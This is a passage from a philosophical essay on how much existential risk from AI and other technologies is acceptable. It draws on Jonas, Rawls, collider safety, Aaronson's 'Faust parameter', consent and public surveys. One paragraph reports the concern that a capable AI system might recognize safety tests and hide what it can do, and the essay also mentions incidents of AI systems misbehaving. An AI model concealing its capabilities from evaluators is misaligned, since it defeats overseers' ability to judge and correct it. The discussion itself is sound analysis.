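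Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) quotes Bankman-Fried's main doubt about the set-up, which is whether the two Earths are in universes that cannot interact. If they are in the same universe, he said, a second Earth might not double the value, because people from the first might have settled it eventually. In that case, winning only saves time. If humanity could settle another planet within 10,000 years and would then flourish for a billion, the second Earth arrives 10,000 years early, and the gain justifies a risk of only about one in 100,000, not 49%.

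## How small a risk is small enough

Jonas held that humanity must never be a stake in anyone's wager. Taken literally, this would forbid even everyday acts such as crossing a street. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses one, there is some chance that he starts a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts that chance above 10^-30 (one in a million trillion trillion), but he still crosses streets, and he would not object to an AI system with a 10^-30 chance of ending civilization. Some risks must therefore be acceptable, and anyone who opposes a risky project has to explain which risks are unacceptable.

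Crossing a street could start a catastrophe, but so could staying at home, since a meeting that never happens can matter as much as one that does. Nobody has any reason to think that crossing is more dangerous, so a person can decide on other grounds. Most dangerous projects are not balanced in this way. For example, the physicists who worried that testing a bomb might ignite the atmosphere had no similar reason to fear leaving it untested.

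### Why bad forecasts should count for more

Jonas did not name a highest acceptable probability. His rule was that when forecasts conflict, people should "give ear to those that warn" of catastrophe, a phrase Bertrand Guillaume quotes. He gave three reasons for this rule.

Jonas argued that attempts at great change fail more often than they succeed. Most mutations fail too, but evolution takes small steps, so a bad mutation kills an individual and the species survives. Technology takes huge steps without this protection. Jonas thought people could accept many failures in small matters but none where the damage would be total and irreversible. His claim about how often people fail is doubtful, since vaccines and electric light succeeded, but his conclusion hardly depends on it. Suppose that each of 50 steps has a 5% chance of failing. If people can recover from failures, they can expect two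 or three and will keep the rest of their progress. If any failure is fatal, they have about an 8% chance of surviving all 50 steps.

Jonas also argued that technological developments escape the control of the people who start them. People take the first step freely, but they come to depend on what they have built, and turning back gets harder. A city that has spread out around the car cannot simply give up cars. This is a reason to take warnings seriously early on, though how hard it is to turn back is a matter of degree. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Developers can evidently still correct their course to some extent.

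His remaining reason is that people could lose what they inherited from evolution, including the ability to tell good from bad, and could not rebuild it. This concerns the size of the loss but does not establish how likely a loss must be before it counts.

Jonas required the danger to be well founded, but he did not explain in detail what makes it so. Guillaume reads him as saying that probability is not decisive and that a mere possibility is enough. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle in law, under which governments adjust provisional measures as they learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. But if a mere possibility were enough, the rule would forbid banning a dangerous technology as well as using it, because somebody can always imagine that the ban will lead to a nuclear war.

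The philosopher Henry Shue has proposed a more useful test. He regards a danger as likely enough to act on if people understand the mechanism that would cause the harm and can see that the conditions for it are building up. This test requires evidence but no exact probability, and it excludes the street crossing.

### Rawls's conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described more exactly when people should judge options by their worst possible outcomes. He asked how people would choose principles for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they should use maximin, the worst-case rule that Bostrom rejects for existential risk.

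Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who receives an excellent offer from Chicago. To accept it he must fly, and the plane might crash, so maximin would keep him in the dull job for life. Rawls knew that the rule was unsuitable in general and recommended it only when

- people have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities,
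- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and
- the other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The flight to Chicago meets only the last of these conditions. Airlines have a long safety record, and the New Yorker cares a lot about getting a better job.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to define a limited precautionary principle, and added that people should consider only realistic outcomes. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024), Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter call his paper seminal. They report that philosophers increasingly defend a special precautionary principle for catastrophes, although many still doubt that one principle could cover every kind of precaution.

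Rawls's condition about gains closely resembles Jonas's surplus premise. Jonas forbade gambling everything for benefits that people can do without, and Rawls has people ignore gains above a guaranteed minimum when they hardly care about them. But people may care intensely about something they do not need, as a collector might who risks a great deal for a rare stamp, so a benefit can meet Jonas's condition without meeting Rawls's. Economists who set γ at 2 or 3 assume a gradual version of Rawls's condition, since on their figures wealth beyond ten times today's consumption adds very little. If γ is 1, people never stop caring about further gains, so the condition fails.

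Break-even risk helps explain why the conditions belong together. In the earlier example, people at 60 points who gambled everything to reach 100 broke even at a 40% risk. With a limit that high, even a rough estimate of the danger may be enough to decide. If winning would add only a hundredth of a point, the break-even risk is about one in 6,000. To justify the gamble, people would have to be confident that an unprecedented technology was safer than that, and they rarely can be. They can therefore refuse without claiming that the loss is infinite, and they give up very little if they turn out to have been too cautious.

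Rawls's argument for choosing by the worst case also requires a guaranteed minimum. If humanity is likely to perish from some other cause, refusing the gamble doesn't guarantee that minimum, and the argument no longer applies.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle against taking risks would rule out every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of nuclear power in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). Activists in the 1970s and 1980s feared meltdowns and radioactive waste, and they helped to make nuclear plants slow and expensive to build. He argues that this left the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. The risk of climate change was therefore a precautionary argument for nuclear power.

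Gardiner answers by restricting the principle to realistic disasters. People can imagine a disaster on either side of a choice, but far fewer disasters are realistic. His other conditions narrow the principle further. Giving up nuclear power did not guarantee people an acceptable minimum, so the principle doesn't require it. Giving up slightly faster computers that might end humanity would leave people with the computers they already have, so the principle supports refusing them and provides no matching argument for accepting them. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers.

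With this restriction, the principle cannot guide a choice where refusing is also dangerous, and supporters of risky technologies usually say that it is. Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with the heart patient will also deny that people care little about what superintelligence could give them. The principle then cannot settle the argument, but it does help identify what the two sides disagree about.

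Other philosophers doubt the principle itself. Gardiner claims that it matches people's intuitions about central cases, including the standard environmental ones. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this and argues that no single formula could capture the various ways in which people are cautious. Martin Peterson has proved that a strict precautionary rule, which always prefers the act less likely to end in disaster, conflicts with some plausible assumptions, including that a change in ordinary benefits can balance a small enough change in the chance of disaster. Defenders replied that his proof does not apply when probabilities are unknown or values are hard to compare, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends it to those cases. These results are a serious problem for anyone who would accept no added risk of extinction for any benefit, but less of one for someone who follows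 Gardiner only when the benefits are slight and the probabilities unclear.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicist Arthur Compton helped lead the American atomic bomb project. According to an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

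The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how anyone had calculated Compton's figure of three in a million. The physicists' report on atmospheric ignition contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Because Compton seems never to have corrected the interview, Kent infers that he really did regard that as about the highest risk worth taking for the bomb.

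Häggström cites the report's request for further work as evidence that the physicists went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. Kent and Bethe think the analysis ruled out the danger, because a bomb could not plausibly create the conditions for the reaction to spread. The report mentioned a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in a more complicated way than its calculations covered.

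By Shue's test, the fear was reasonable when physicists first raised it, since they knew that nitrogen nuclei could fuse but did not yet know how much energy the air would lose. If Bethe is right, igniting the air was no longer a realistic danger by the time of the bomb test. There was still a chance that good physicists had made a mistake, and it would have been unwise to ignore it. Jonas's requirement that a danger be well founded gives no guidance on how to treat such a chance.

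The purpose of the bomb makes the case even harder. Its builders had feared that Germany would get one first, which would have been a terrible harm rather than the loss of an extra benefit. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, while the war with Japan went on.

### Collider safety

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the Earth. The main fear was a "killer strangelet", a particle of a hypothetical kind of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. For this to happen, such matter would have to be stable, some of it would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce it. Physicists have theoretical arguments against all three assumptions, and Kent says that experts generally find these arguments convincing.

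Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made killer strangelets at all often, the Moon would no longer exist. Astronomers also do not see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate. The groups used these observations to calculate upper bounds on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation.

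One group's main upper bound on the risk was one in 50 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The other group's most cautious bound was one in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000. In its first draft, that group had set the bound at one in 10,000, which allows up to 600,000 expected deaths, and had described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A government would be unlikely to approve any other experiment because its expected death toll was no more than 600,000.

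The group with the stricter bound added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, each with a possible risk of one in 50 million. A collider with exactly that risk would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point during those 500 million years.

After Kent criticized the first draft, the revised paper dropped the reassuring descriptions and declined to judge what risk would be acceptable. It still treated the theoretical arguments as sufficient. Kent complains that, as far as he knows, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper, and that its website still offered the old version in April 2003.

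His criticism does not show that the collider was dangerous. The Moon's survival sets only an upper bound on the risk, given some assumptions about how strangelets behave, and the true risk may have been zero. Since the theoretical arguments for the collider's safety are good, the killer strangelet probably fails Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. If it met that requirement, the other conditions would favor stopping the experiment, because people can live acceptably without knowing the results of heavy-ion collisions.

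Kent wanted reviewers to have a standard before they began. He used established policy on radiation hazards to work out that the risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10^-15 a year, even if future generations are given no weight. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that government agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks when they think the benefits outweigh them.

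A limit as low as Kent's may be impossible to verify, because at such low probabilities the chance that the reviewers are wrong may be far larger than the risk they have calculated. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the theoretical argument contains a serious mistake, and one in a million that the collider is fatal if it does. The combined risk is one in a billion, a million times Kent's limit, and nobody could make the argument reliable enough to meet that limit. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord and two colleagues, raises this kind of problem and discusses the later collider at CERN.

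### The Faust parameter

In 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, to the extent that those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

The table compares his figure with the others, using today's population of eight billion.

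| Source of the figure | Risk regarded as acceptable | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aaronson | 2% | 160 million |
| First draft of one collider review | One in 10,000 over ten years | 800,000 |
| Compton | Three in a million | 24,000 |
| Kent | 10^-15 a year | One every 125,000 years |

The prizes differ, which explains some of the spread. But Aaronson's prize is still a surplus benefit by the need definition, because people can live acceptably without a theory of quantum gravity. For someone with 40 years left, a 2% risk of death takes away nearly ten months of expected life. A curious scientist might gladly accept that loss, but Aaronson's gamble would impose it on eight billion people, many of whom do not share his interest in physics. Under Jonas's conditional rule, they have no obligation to share it, whatever the risk.

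Readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, and he corrected them in a later post. His actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He thought the race was about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. That is a different argument for going ahead, because it depends on the other dangers people face rather than on their curiosity.

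Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a limit for AI development in general. He declines to give his own value, except to say that it is far above 10^-30 and far below the present risk, which he thinks is well over 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may apparently do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and so may his competitors. After a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. If n releases each carry an independent risk p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

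| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If instead there were a 2% chance that all these systems are deadly and a 98% chance that none is, the first release would show which is true, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed. Real releases probably lie between these extremes. Surviving one system is some evidence that similar systems are safe, but little evidence that a much more capable one is.

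A limit of this kind therefore makes more sense when it covers the total risk of the whole undertaking. Keeping that total to 2% over 35 independent releases would allow each a risk of only about one in 1,700. Aaronson's definition supports this reading, since people can learn the answers to the greatest questions only once. Each answer they learn leaves less to gain, so the risk they accept for the rest should shrink too.

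### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows the odds, the decision can depend on who has to provide the evidence. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin to define the precautionary principle. Their statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces, places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity, not on the public. Häggström likewise thinks AI developers should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

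Aaronson, by contrast, pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until it did some fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and toasters. He also worried that constant false alarms would teach the public to ignore real ones. Waiting for some harm before worrying is sensible for ordinary products, because their makers can learn from accidents, but it is of little use when the first serious accident might cause human extinction.

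Who should have to provide evidence depends partly on whether the surplus premise holds. If people can refuse a project and still live acceptably, they lose little by refusing it by mistake, so it is fair to make the developer prove that it is safe. But if many people would die without the project, those who want to stop it owe them some evidence too.

Developers have so far found safety hard to prove. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. Häggström compares this to the report on igniting the atmosphere. He also doubts that tests before release can prove a system safe, because testers can never try every situation it will meet, a capable system might recognize the tests and hide what it can do, and the testers are already exposed to it. Cotra calls the science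 of these risks "nascent" and says it is hard to bound them confidently even a few months ahead.

A recent case shows how hard it is to establish that a risk is small. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable of such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

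If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, a more capable successor may not be. METR raised a related concern in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

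"Low" is also hard to compare with any of the limits in the first table without a number. A risk of one in a thousand sounds low, and it is one-twentieth of Aaronson's limit but more than 300 times Compton's. The reviewers' doubts suggest that nobody could yet defend such a number with much confidence, so advanced AI clearly meets Rawls's condition about unreliable probabilities.

Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable risks in advance, begin the research long before the experiment, and involve experts with no stake in the outcome. METR's October review only partly met these standards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

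## Who may consent to a risk to everyone

A climber can accept a 1% risk of death without anyone's permission because only their own life is at stake, but a company that accepts a 1% risk of ending humanity is risking other people's lives, however carefully it has measured the risk. Much of the objection would disappear if those people agreed. But it is hard to say what would count as agreement among eight billion people, and harder to say who could agree on behalf of people who do not exist yet.

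### Presumed approval

According to Jonas, a statesman may risk his nation without holding a vote if he can, ideally, presume the approval of the people he represents, but nobody can presume the approval of future people whom a gamble might leave nonexistent or degraded.

Doctors make a similar presumption when an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery. They operate without asking because she would otherwise die before she woke, and almost anyone would want the operation. They may not straighten her nose at the same time, even if they are nearly sure she would be pleased, because that can wait until she can answer. Jonas's exception for statesmen is likewise limited to extreme emergencies. Unlike the head of an AI company, a statesman also holds an office that entitles him to act for his people.

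The test is useful only if it is based on what people would have accepted before they knew the result, which living people can answer for themselves. Judgments made afterward will probably favor the gamble, however reckless it was. Suppose a laboratory takes a 30% risk of ending humanity and succeeds. The survivors will probably be grateful, and so will their descendants, many of whom would not have been born otherwise. If the laboratory fails, nobody will be left to condemn it, whereas a statesman who ruins his country usually leaves somebody alive to blame him.

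### Why medical consent does not transfer

Informed consent became a central requirement of medical research partly in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. Under the Nuremberg Code, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the subject's voluntary consent "is absolutely essential." A patient who understands the risks of a treatment can refuse it. Asveld (2006) observes in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* that medical practice typically involves only one patient, so her refusal need not affect anyone else's treatment.

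Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn report that several authors want to apply informed consent to new nanomaterials, whose hazards are so poorly understood that it is difficult to set exposure limits. This could work in a factory, where an employer can explain the dangers to ten workers and give other tasks to those who refuse. Nobody could make such an arrangement for people who refuse the risk from a superintelligence, because they would be exposed to it anywhere on Earth.

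Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, perhaps the closest analogy in the literature on consent. If everyone may veto such a project, it will not go ahead. He fears that such vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made people wealthy. If the project does not need everyone's agreement, some people will bear a risk they have not accepted. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, would not call this second arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out."

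Giving everyone a veto over projects that risk everything people have would be too strong a rule, because one fanatic could block a defence against an asteroid. It would still do less damage than a broader veto, which would have let a few objectors stop railways and vaccines.

The agreement of every adult would not be enough either, because more than two billion people are children. Parents may consent to dangerous heart surgery that a sick child needs, but not to an equally dangerous operation to make a healthy child taller. Jonas's conditional rule makes much the same distinction.

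### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person, whether or not that person has agreed to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He decided what is reasonable by comparing individuals' complaints one by one, so small benefits to a billion people cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. This differs from expected value, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. It also gives nobody a veto, because a complaint against a project counts for little if someone else has a stronger complaint against stopping it.

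Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by the losers' complaints afterwards. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick uses the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, but about a thousand children will have died so that the others could avoid a paralysed leg. Frick defends judging by prospects.

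If we judge a risk by each person's prospects, a gamble with humanity's survival can be permissible. Suppose again that a technology will either add 20 years to everyone's life or kill everyone at once. The table shows what people of different ages can expect.

| Years left without the technology | Expected years with a 20% risk of extinction | Expected years with a 30% risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
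| 10 | 24 | 21 |
| 40 | 48 | 42 |
| 70 | 72 | 63 |

At a 20% risk, everybody's life expectancy rises, so nobody has a complaint if people care only about how long they live. At a 30% risk, a child with 70 years left loses seven years of life expectancy and has a complaint. But an old man with 10 years left would gain 11 years of life expectancy from the gamble, so his complaint against refusing it may be stronger than the child's complaint against taking it. A contractualist who judges by each person's prospects might therefore permit even the 30% risk.

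Judging by actual losses seems more protective, because the child would lose 70 years if the gamble failed, while nobody would lose more than 20 if it were refused. But if only the size of the loss mattered, people could hardly justify any air travel, since a passenger who dies in a crash loses far more than the others would have lost by taking the train. In 1998 Scanlon relied on a duty to take reasonable precautions to avoid results like this, and he later gave up the view that a complaint should not weaken as the harm becomes less likely.

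A compromise is to multiply the worst loss by the chance that anybody will suffer it. For the child, the expected loss from taking the gamble is then 20% of 70 years, or 14 years, and the expected loss from refusing it is 80% of 20 years, or 16 years, so the gamble is permissible again. Now suppose that the technology kills each person independently with a probability of 20%. Everyone's prospects are the same as before, but about 1.6 billion people are practically certain to die. The compromise forbids this version because the worst loss is now certain to fall on somebody. It therefore forbids a technology that is sure to kill about a fifth of humanity but permits one with a 20% chance of killing everyone, although only the second could end the species.

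A contractualist can still object to the extinction gamble on behalf of living people. Parents may care more about their children's survival than about another 20 years for themselves, and the table leaves this out. People who would get no share of the benefit can also object, however small the risk. But someone who offered enough of the benefit and promised to share it fairly could in principle meet both objections.

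### What people not yet born can object to

A person who is never conceived has no prospects that a gamble could worsen, and no loss to complain of. Jonas agrees, holding that what does not exist has no claims. He also finds it absurd to ask what the future has ever done for us, because the duty he has in mind does not depend on getting anything in return. Parents likewise owe care to a newborn whether or not the child repays them.

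Jonas cannot derive a duty to continue the species even from the example of the newborn. Parents owe a child care because they brought it into existence, and nobody has yet brought unconceived people into existence. He concludes that nobody has a right corresponding to the duty to have descendants at all.

Jonas does give rights to people who will exist in any case. In *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations*, from Harper's (2007), he writes that they may hold their ancestors responsible for having thoughtlessly and avoidably "spoiled the world or the human constitution for them." They can blame even distant ancestors for the conditions in which they live, though only their parents for their existence.

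Parfit's difficulty applies here, because a different policy would have led to the births of different people. Contractualists can answer that a complaint may belong to whoever occupies a certain position. Suppose a landlord leaves poison in a flat and lets it cheaply. Without the poison, the tenant could not have afforded the flat, and someone else would have lived there. Still, the landlord owed a safe flat to whoever moved in. People who inherit a ruined world, or who grow up unable to take responsibility for their lives, could complain in the same way.

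This answer applies to a gamble that might degrade our descendants, but not to one that might prevent them from existing. Contractualism therefore protects the essence of humanity better than its existence. If everyone alive accepted a painless end to the species, no individual would have a complaint, and Jonas could object only by appealing to the duty he thinks we have to the idea of the human being.

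### Asking the public

Since individual consent is impossible, Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and an electorate that understands it. He would want this even if AI were certain not to cause a catastrophe, because successful AI could also disrupt every part of the labor market. In August 2025 he saw neither elections of this kind nor an electorate that understood the risk.

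Two months later, the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." The second condition makes consent a requirement separate from safety. The statement does not specify how large a majority would be needed, or whether the public means that of one country or the whole world.

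Half of Americans describe themselves as worried about AI, as do 48% of those who use it every day, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In August 2026, 30% said AI made them angry, up from 19% in late 2024. In the same survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

These answers do not measure how much risk people would accept. Someone may want strict regulation because they fear for their job, or worry about extinction but consider the benefits worth the risk. People are much more evenly divided when a question mentions both benefits and risks. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found that 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. AIPI's *AI Safety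 Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, notes that pollsters have rarely measured public preferences about AI regulation against the tradeoffs.

An Australian survey came closer to asking about the gamble itself. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of 933 respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's calculation, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra years alone. Häggström had guessed that most people would reject a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe even for a chance to live to 1,000. The survey partly supports his guess, though about half of the respondents did not rule out the risk for a much smaller benefit.

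Eighty percent of respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. In Bostrom's basic model, the 10-year delay reduces the average person's remaining life from about 1,330 years to about 1,090, because many people die in the meantime. Either most Australians do not expect AI to bring such long lives, or they care about something the model leaves out, such as what happens to humanity after they die.

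The survey asked about catastrophe, and respondents may have pictured something less than extinction. If so, those who refused a 1% risk would presumably also refuse a 1% risk of extinction, but those who accepted it might refuse if the risk were of extinction.

The answers also seem to depend on what the question mentions. Ninety-four percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. If the same people answered both questions, at least two in five demanded that standard but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe when the question mentioned large benefits. One of the researchers on an earlier survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, did not know whether its results would have changed if the questions had made the tradeoffs more obvious.

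Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which people considered whether they would take one pill from a pile of a billion for $220,000, knowing that exactly one pill was deadly. About half refused. If a life is worth $10 million, one cent would compensate for a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and a single flight is more than 30 times as dangerous as taking the pill. People who refuse the pill but take flights are probably not applying a consistent limit to risk. They may recoil from staking their lives for money, whatever the odds. Some of the Australians may have felt the same way about staking everyone's lives, and Jonas would say they were right. But their answers would then reflect a principle, and we could learn little from them about the highest probability they could accept.

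Respondents may also know too little for their answers to count as informed consent. In a survey of American adults in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 46% used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them little or not at all. Most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI, but few claimed advanced knowledge. Most people also vote on taxes without advanced knowledge of economics, but they can later replace a government whose taxes they dislike. They could not take back their consent after a fatal gamble.

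Even a well-informed majority may lack the authority to accept a risk to human survival. Many constitutions protect people's lives from majorities, so 60% of a city's voters are not allowed to expose the other 40% to a deadly experiment for its benefits. A large vote in favor would answer the complaint that a few executives were deciding for everyone, but it would not give the majority the right to risk the minority's lives or humanity's future. The majority would not need that right to vote against the project.

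### The costs of a ban

Banning a technology also affects people who have not agreed to the ban. A woman with an incurable disease may want developers to go ahead at almost any risk, and a ban could deprive her of the only treatment that would have saved her. If she may veto the ban and her neighbor may veto the technology, no policy is possible. Choosing between the ban and the technology therefore requires a reason besides consent.

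The usual reason is that imposing a danger on someone is worse than failing to provide a benefit. A patient may try an experimental drug because only she will suffer if it fails, but she may not put it in the water supply, even if that is the only way to save her life. The woman with the incurable disease is in the second position, because nobody can build a superintelligence that endangers only the people who want it. Her need therefore does not by itself entitle her to endanger everyone else. Her death would still be just as bad, and supporters of a ban have a strong duty to look for safer treatments.

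A ban would also have to apply to people who had no say in making it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Some of these governments are not democratic, and citizens of small countries would have little influence on the terms. But these people have no say in the race either. If the ban is a mistake, they or their children can press to change it, unless it has become permanent.

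### The charge of authoritarianism

Critics have long suspected that Jonas's ethics would require a dictatorship. He worried most about a slow ecological disaster caused by growing production, consumption and population. Preventing it would require sacrifices from almost everybody, and he doubted that people in rich democracies would make them. Dinneen quotes his remark that the situation might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights." Jonas admired the frugality that Marxism preached, and he considered whether rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good.

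The political theorist Kerry Whiteside argues that authoritarianism follows from Jonas's premises, since most people find the relevant science hard to understand and do not want to limit themselves. He also complains that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealized communist state. Another critic, Marianna Gensabella Furnari, finds the noble lie self-contradictory, because it coerces people into a responsibility they ought to take on freely.

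Dinneen answers that Jonas wrote about tyranny to prevent it. Jonas thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss, a method he called the heuristics of fear. On Dinneen's reading, the passages about tyranny use this method to show readers what government they may get if they wait too long, so that they will restrain themselves while they still have a choice. Jonas wanted a solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary," and he hoped the grim truth might eventually inspire the many and not just a few. Dinneen also points out that Jonas did examine real communist states and their failings.

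This defence explains why Jonas might have written such passages without wanting a dictatorship. But "compelled if necessary" still means he would accept compulsion if persuasion failed. The noble lie is worse, because people whose rulers deceive them about a danger cannot give informed consent to it or to the sacrifices the rulers demand.

The charge is much weaker against the rule that forbids risking everyone's lives for an improvement. A government can stop a few companies from taking that risk without controlling how billions of people eat, travel and raise families. Democracies already pass and enforce laws against drunk driving, which forbid people to endanger others for their own convenience. The Australian survey also gives some reason to think that voters would accept some restraint, although it is easier to support a delay in a survey than to live with one.

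Enforcement could still become oppressive if it required officials to watch every laboratory and computer in the world. Legislators could reduce that danger by giving a ban an expiry date, publishing the evidence for it, and requiring a new vote to extend it. People who were children when the ban began could then help decide whether to keep it.

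## Staking everything to avert something worse

A ban on a dangerous technology is easiest to defend when people can live acceptably without it. But refusing a gamble might lead to world tyranny or leave humanity exposed to another danger that could kill everyone. Jonas's conditional rule permits staking everything in some cases to avert the greatest evil, but his absolute rule forbids staking humanity even then. Philosophers argued about a case of this kind in the 1950s, when many people in the West feared they would have to choose between nuclear war and Soviet rule.

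### Jaspers and the life worth living

In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers warned that nuclear war could end humanity and that total rule, as practised by the Nazis and the Soviets, could end human freedom. He thought nuclear war would come sooner or later unless people abolished war altogether. As Bousquet explains in *Nuclear existentialism* (2024), Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight and refused to accept total rule as a way to avoid nuclear war. He wrote that "individual life as well as all life" may be staked for the sake of a life worth living.

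Jaspers thought that people are most fully human when they act freely and are willing to die for something beyond survival. Under complete totalitarian rule, he argued, people would not even live as animals do in nature, because their own technology would consume them. He did not want a nuclear war. He hoped that fear of the bomb would change enough individuals to make a new kind of politics possible, which could abolish war.

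His appeal to sacrifice is much more convincing when one life is at stake than when all life is. A soldier who dies for his country's freedom gives up his own life, and other people may live to enjoy that freedom. Someone who stakes all life also stakes the lives of people who would rather live under a tyrant than die, and if he loses, nobody will be left to be free. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who greatly admired Jaspers's book, made a related point in 1961. According to Bousquet, he argued that nuclear war would make sacrifice meaningless, because nobody would remain to remember the dead or benefit from what they did.

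In 1958 the American writer Irving Kristol asked whether no world might be preferable to some worlds. *The Quick and the Dead*, an editorial in Worldview that year, answered that it never could be. A man may choose death for himself, the editors wrote, but only so that others can live. They added that in five hundred or a thousand years it would not seem very important whether the Americans or the Russians had won. That is plausible only if Soviet rule would not last that long after a Soviet victory.

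### Hook, Russell and the chance of recovery

The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) held that the Cold War was about human freedom, including the freedom to say no to tyranny. His main opponent was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Russell recalls in his *Autobiography* that Hook thought human extinction would be better than Russian rule.

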